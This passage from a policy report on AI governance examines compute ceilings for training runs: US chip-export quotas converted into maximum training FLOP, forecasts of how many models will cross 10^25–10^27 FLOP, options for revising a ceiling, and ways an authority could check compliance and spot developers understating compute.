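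Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the stated aim is to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, but it sets no quota for these countries.

### A ceiling tied to American sales

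The United States has one working export limit that moves with ordinary purchases. In January 2026 the bureau began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where before it had presumed against them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter has to show that:

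TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers

Both sides of the formula refer to the same product, and the American figure covers the period from the product's launch to the application date. The bureau wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply.

If American purchases are taken as the typical need, this ceiling has a headroom ratio of 0.5. But those purchases include chips for serving users as well as for training, and they are American, so the ceiling isn't tied to what Chinese developers ordinarily use.

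*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* reports an estimate that Nvidia may have sold around 2 million H200s in the United States. If that is right, the formula would allow up to 1 million for China. This ceiling can only rise, because it depends on cumulative sales. Each comparable product has its own ceiling. The bureau can still approve far fewer chips, because the formula is one condition among several.

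A ceiling of this type adjusts without a new rule, which would be attractive in an AI licence. But it also lets the seller influence its own limit, because for every two H200s it sells to American customers, it can sell one more to China. Once American customers move to newer chips, the ceiling for the old product stops growing, regardless of whether the danger has changed.

IFP, an American think tank, objects that the two markets compete for the same parts. If the supply of the memory that both chips use were fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the faster B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing performance of the exported H200s. This is a worst case, since higher prices would probably bring some extra memory to market. The rule is meant to prevent such delays by making exporters certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert manufacturing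 capacity.

### What the quotas mean in training runs

An authority can convert any of these quotas into the largest run that the chips could complete. For 50,000 H100s over 90 days at 40% utilisation, the sum is:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The table applies the same assumptions to the other quotas. It counts each H200 as one H100 because their processing performance is the same. IFP's figures imply that a B200 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, and the table uses that value for the GB300, a newer chip in the B200's family.

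| Limit or tier | Chips, in H100s | Largest 90-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access without a licence, November 2026 | 750 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Small orders for one year, 2025 framework | 1,700 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 GB300s, 2026 draft | 2,300 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Country quota, 2025 framework | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Country quota with assurances | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| National company authorisation for 2027 | 320,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
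| 100,000 GB300s, 2026 draft | 230,000 | 7 × 10^26 |
| 200,000 GB300s, 2026 draft | 460,000 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| H200 ceiling for China, if US sales were 2 million | 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

The country quota would have been enough for a training run larger than any on Epoch AI's list except xAI's biggest. One nationally authorised company could have reached Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP in three months. Even under the small-order exemption, a company using one year's allowance could have matched DeepSeek-V3's training compute in about 51 days. After three years of such orders, it would have had 5,100 chips and could have completed a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's training compute.

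A quota that looks modest for a country's data centres can be ample for training, because serving users takes chips all year, while a training run needs them for only a few months. A country that needs 50,000 chips for ordinary use has enough hardware for a frontier training run of early 2025, if it can free those chips for that long.

Usually it can't free all of them. The largest run depends on the share of chips that keep serving customers:

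largest run = chips × (1 − share in service) × speed × utilisation × time

| Share of 50,000 H100s serving users | Largest 90-day run on the rest (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| 80% | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 95% | 7.8 × 10^24 |

At 80%, the remaining chips could still train a model with more compute than was used for GPT-4. A country with a large cloud industry and little AI research might be at roughly that level. Any one developer could do less, because the spare chips would probably belong to several companies at different sites, and some would be busy with experiments. If 20 companies had 500 spare chips each, none could exceed 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days on its own.

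Serving users keeps chips out of a large training run only while the owners want to keep their customers. A government that wanted to train a dangerous model could order every data centre to stop other work, and with all 50,000 chips it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. An authority worried about breakout time should therefore count all the chips, while one concerned with licence holders' normal business can subtract those that serve users.

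It can also restrict what owners do with the chips. Companies with an authorisation under the 2025 framework would have needed special permission to train the most advanced closed models outside the allied countries. They could still have run models for customers there, and could have fine-tuned such a model using up to 25% of its original training operations. For a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4, that would have allowed 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, about six times the compute used to train GPT-4.

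The November 2026 rule also distinguishes between uses, exempting recommendation systems on shopping sites and social media. Someone then has to check that a data centre claiming the exemption isn't also training a language model.

### Objections from sellers and importing countries

Morrison Foerster attributes the end of the 2025 framework partly to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The commercial objection is that a chip maker loses every sale above a quota, and a customer that can't buy American chips has a reason to help a Chinese supplier improve. Eastland (2026) reports in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* that the Commerce Department later sided with the critics, calling the framework "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous".

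The Biden White House had argued almost the opposite, that the framework would make licensing easier for both large and small orders and spread American technology. This was plausible for small buyers, because 1,700 H100s is about 26 times the cluster in the earlier university example. It was less plausible for a fast-growing cloud company in the middle group that had no authorisation, because it would have faced refusal once its country's quota was used up.

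Importing countries complained that their allocation was unfair as well as too small. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argues that the framework would have created artificial scarcity in about 150 countries and then let a few American companies hand out the limited supply. Local companies could apply for national authorisations, but they needed a separate one for each country and an arrangement between their government and Washington.

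The best reply is that a few large companies with audited data centres are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones. An AI authority will be tempted to favour large companies for the same reason. It could get most of the benefit by holding every applicant to the same security standard and setting allowances regardless of where a company is based. The current rule doesn't go that far, because it exempts American-owned buyers in the five newly restricted countries, but not their local competitors, if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

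Ownership is harder to deal with. The 2025 framework classified a company by the country of its ultimate parent. Without such a test, a company refused chips at home could buy them through a foreign subsidiary, just as an incumbent could collect extra equal shares by splitting itself up. But the test seems harsh on Volvo. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* points out that the Swedish car maker would have counted as Chinese because Geely owns most of it. Exempting subsidiaries that can prove they keep their chips and models separate would reduce the harm but require more inspections.

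Importers also objected to depending on decisions made abroad. Under the framework, either government could end the arrangement behind a national authorisation, and nobody knew what the quotas would be after 2027. Data centres take years to plan and pay for, so a company might hesitate to build one that it couldn't later fill. Any authority that can lower allowances creates some of this risk. Publishing allowances several years ahead reduces the risk, but the authority then can't correct the ceiling as quickly.

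## Revising the ceiling and checking that it works

Even if the authority leaves a compute ceiling unchanged, growing training budgets use up its headroom, and better methods let a run at the ceiling produce a more capable model. An authority that monitors headroom will therefore want to raise the ceiling, while one that monitors capability will want to lower it.

### Why the two kinds of drift conflict

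Suppose the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP and the headroom ratio is 10. If needs grow fivefold in a year, the authority would have to raise the ceiling to 5 × 10^26 to keep that ratio. If methods become three times as efficient over the same year, it would have to cut the ceiling to about 3.3 × 10^25 to hold capability where it was. These two ceilings differ by a factor of 15 after one year and 225 after two, so a ceiling set between them would achieve neither aim.

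The authority therefore has to decide what the ceiling is for. If the ceiling is meant to keep models below a dangerous level of capability, the authority should lower it as training becomes more efficient. It shouldn't raise it because developers want larger runs, since their demand doesn't make those runs safer. If the ceiling is only meant to stop training from outpacing the authority's inspectors, the authority can raise it as they gain experience.

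Heim and Koessler also think it isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall. They see better algorithms as a reason to lower it, but would raise it if research showed that the models it covers pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brought in so many small developers that the duties became burdensome and oversight expensive. The last reason is much weaker for a cap on dangerous training, since it would be worse if more people could afford a dangerous run. Heim and Koessler also mention the number and skill of malicious actors, and how well society can cope with attacks and failures. For example, if software companies fixed most of the flaws that a model could exploit, a higher ceiling might become acceptable.

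### Kumar and Manning's forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed various amounts of training compute by the end of 2028. They first estimated how fast all computing used for AI would grow. Training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023, while Romeo Dean's forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, was that AI computing would grow 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold a year.

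They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, serving users and other work. To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they used a regular pattern in the database:

A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, and A(m) is the share of all training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller. Past values of k are mostly between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models below a tenth of the largest run receive 10% of the compute, and larger models receive the other 90%.

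The number of models also depends on the share of total compute that the largest run uses, which Kumar and Manning vary between 5% and 50%. At 5%, there is enough compute for about 56 average-sized models within a factor of ten of the largest, compared with only about five at 50%.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows count all models released by the end of each year, and the last row counts only that year's new models.

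| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of new models above a fixed line grows each year. By the forecast's medians, about 17 models would cross 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and about 34 in 2028. Under a cap at that level, developers would have to shrink those runs, abandon them or apply for exceptions. But the forecast assumes no cap. If companies kept spending as much on training under a cap, they would probably do more runs close to the limit.

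A line at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run would cover about 15 new models every year, which would make staffing much easier for a regulator to plan. Kumar and Manning caution that the choice also depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from how close a model is to the frontier. A line at that level could only be a threshold for duties, because a cap there would forbid the runs used to set it.

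The intervals leave out some uncertainty. If Kumar and Manning weight the two growth rates equally, the median for models above 10^25 in 2028 rises from 165 to 195. If smaller models receive a much larger share of compute than the database suggests, with k between 0.5 and 0.7, it rises to 359. The database includes only notable models, so it misses more and more of the models above a fixed threshold as the frontier rises further above it.

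Kumar and Manning also applied the method to 2020–2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. But they built the method using data from those years, so this is a weak test of how well it predicts.

### Counts since the forecast

The forecast has been reasonably accurate so far, but there has been little time to test it. When it appeared in April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's list had 33 by the middle of that year, up from 24 at the end of 2024. At that pace, the list would have reached about 42 by December, close to the forecast of 45. Adding the 22 models that Epoch AI thought might also qualify would give 55 by mid-2025, still within the forecast's interval.

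By July 2025, three models estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP had come out (Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4), which already reached the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projects slightly more, with about 10 such models by 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027. This similarity only modestly supports Kumar and Manning's forecast, because both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's data.

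The forecast for models near the frontier looks less reliable. Once xAI released Grok-3, a model needed at least 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP to be within a factor of ten of the largest run. Only four of the 25 models with compute figures on Epoch AI's list, including Grok-3, used more than 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The forecast's interval for new models in 2025 starts at seven. Half the year remained and eight listed models had no compute figure, so the forecast may still have come true. But one company's large jump in compute can leave most of its competitors outside that range.

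Later counts are less reliable because developers of the largest closed models publish little. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* cautions that its coverage depends on public information and that its charts show only models with estimates. To find lesser-known models above 10^25, Epoch AI partly relied on test leaderboards, looking for models that scored at least as well as the weaker models known to exceed that level. This will work less well over time, because developers can now reach those scores with less compute. A licensing authority could count runs from its own records instead.

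### Ways to revise the number

Lawmakers can fix the number in statute until they pass another law. California's SB 53 does this with its threshold of 10^26, although a state department can recommend changes. The FRONTIER Act would also put 10^26 in its definition of a frontier model, according to the text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, but it identifies the developers it covers through separate technical specifications. Anyone who prefers the existing number only has to delay a new law. Under a cap, developers with the most efficient methods would often prefer it because they can train more capable models each year without more compute, while developers that depend on larger runs would lobby for an increase.

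Another option is for an agency to propose a new number and the legislature to approve it. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills, S. 2938 would set the line at 10^26 unless Congress approved a rule from the Energy Secretary with a different definition. Specialists would do the technical work, but industry or safety campaigners could try to persuade enough members to block the change. The process could also be too slow. If training needs grow fivefold a year, they more than double in six months and grow 25-fold in two years, so the proposal might be out of date before the vote.

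Raising the ceiling on a fixed schedule avoids a new decision each year. The withdrawn chip-export framework of 2025 would have let an authorised company's stock of chips in one country grow eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, on dates set in advance. Companies would lobby hardest while officials were writing the schedule, and could then plan around it. However, the authority would be committing itself to a forecast. Kumar and Manning forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028, a range that suggests how wrong a three-year schedule could be.

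An index adjusts the ceiling automatically. The existing rule on H200 exports to China works this way, since the limit rises with American sales. For training runs, the formula could be:

next ceiling = r × largest licensed run to date

The interval between revisions matters as much as the multiple. If r is 2, the authority revises the ceiling once a year, and somebody always trains right up to it, the ceiling rises from 10^26 to 8 × 10^26 in three years. With revisions every three months, the ceiling could rise sixteenfold in a year, much faster than training needs are growing now.

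If the ceiling were based on the largest licensed run, the leading developer could raise it for everyone, including itself, by doing one run larger than it needed. Using the median licensed run would make this harder, but a company far ahead of the others might then be unable to repeat its own last run. The authority would also have to decide whether to include foreign runs. Including them could allow a company abroad to loosen the domestic ceiling, while leaving them out could put licence holders further behind foreign developers each year.

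An agency with discretion can consider all of this together. Kumar and Manning note that the European Commission's AI Office can raise or lower the EU's 10^25 threshold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have the new secretary adjust its 10^25 threshold every year, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Large developers have an advantage in such decisions because they hold most of the evidence and can afford staff to present it.

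Elections could also move the line, because a cabinet secretary serves the president. The Standard reports that the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. An administration with that view could raise the line until it covered nobody. Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors in the House, wants Democrats to make a pause on advanced AI their top priority from the first day. A secretary who agreed with her might lower the line sharply.

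Lowering the ceiling would also affect existing models. During the bill's initial pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems. If the ceiling fell to 3 × 10^24 FLOP in that period, the restrictions would cover gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies that had lawfully built products on the model might then be unable to update them. An authority that expects to lower its ceiling therefore needs a rule for existing models, or owners of products built on them will oppose reductions.

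The bill would create a board of AI experts to give independent scientific and technical advice, according to the Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. If the board published a recommended ceiling before the secretary decided, everyone could see how far politics had shifted the final one. Europe's fishing ministers have often ignored published scientific advice, so publication alone wouldn't keep the ceiling down.

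### Checking compliance

The authority can start checking compliance before training begins. A developer can declare how many chips it will use, where and for how long, along with the planned number of parameters and training tokens. The authority can then estimate the compute twice, once from the parameters and tokens and once from the chips and how long they will run. If the two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, it should ask the developer why before the run starts.

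Cloud providers can confirm part of the declaration. In the earlier example of 2,000 H100s rented for 91 days, the total could hardly exceed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the provider's records alone would show that the run almost certainly stayed below 10^25. The authority would have to combine records from every provider the developer used, because the developer could split a run between them.

Companies that own their data centres have no outside provider to confirm what they did, so inspectors would need to compare the chips on site with the register, and the declared run with machine logs and saved versions of the model. S. 2938, as Congress.wiki reproduces it, would require the Energy Secretary, within 360 days, to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, including plans to monitor hardware use, compute inputs and cloud deployments.

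The authority can also set a warning level below the legal limit. If the true total may be up to 30% above a developer's estimate, a cap of 10^25 FLOP calls for a warning at about 7.7 × 10^24. On reaching it, the developer would send in its logs so that the authority could recalculate the total. How much time this allows depends on the cluster:

time to respond = (limit − warning level) ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

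At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s take about 33 days to get from that warning level to the limit, while 100,000 take 16 hours. A warning set at a fixed percentage of the limit is therefore enough for a small cluster but nearly useless for a large one. For large clusters, the authority could require a planned stop at the warning level or approve the full length of the run in advance.

Compute records can't show whether a model that complies with the ceiling is dangerous. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would deal with this by having the new department inspect powerful models before release. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The inspections would also help the authority judge the ceiling by showing how capable models of a given size had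 become.

### Signs that the ceiling needs attention

Many runs just below the ceiling could mean that developers are hiding compute. Kumar and Manning's method can be used to spot such a cluster. If k is 1, any two bands with the same ratio between top and bottom should contain about the same number of models. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, an authority could compare runs between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP with those between 6.4 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If it found 12 in the upper band and three in the lower, the ceiling would probably be affecting developers' choices. That wouldn't prove cheating, because honest developers who wanted larger runs would also train close to the ceiling.

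Nobody has yet trained AI under such a cap, so there is no direct evidence of this clustering. The EU's threshold might produce some clustering, because crossing it brings extra duties. Kumar and Manning think such rules could make companies less willing to release models above the line. Epoch AI lists 21 models between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so many developers did cross the threshold, but the list ends before the EU's duties began in August 2025. It also leaves out models below 10^25 FLOP, where a cluster would appear.

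No authority has issued training allowances, so there is no evidence from AI about unused allowances or constant exceptions. The carbon and water schemes show how easily unused rights can build up, but not how often AI developers would leave compute unused.

Capability has already risen without a matching rise in training compute. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, although GPT-5 was the stronger model, and DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a tenth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Neither company was working under a cap, so an authority should expect the same pattern even when everyone reports honestly. Each year, it could test new models trained with about 10^25 FLOP. If they matched the previous year's models trained with 3 × 10^25, progress would be close to the usual threefold gain in efficiency. If they matched the previous year's models trained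 with 10^26, the authority would have good reason to investigate and perhaps lower the ceiling.

| Warning sign | Possible causes | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Runs cluster just below the limit | Developers want larger runs; they are moving work into exempt categories; they are splitting runs or understating compute | Chip logs, synthetic data, and whether several runs contributed to one model |
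| Developers leave most of their allowances unused | The authority overestimated need; methods or business plans changed; developers are saving compute for a large run or using unreported hardware | Several years of use, rules on carrying compute over, and chip purchases |
| The authority grants exceptions constantly | The ceiling is too low for ordinary work; one unusual group needs its own limit; staff approve requests too easily | Who applies, how much extra compute they use, and how often staff refuse |
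| Capability rises but reported compute does not | Methods improved; developers distilled older models or used more compute when answering; reports leave out some training | Capability tests at the same reported compute, parent models, and total hardware use |
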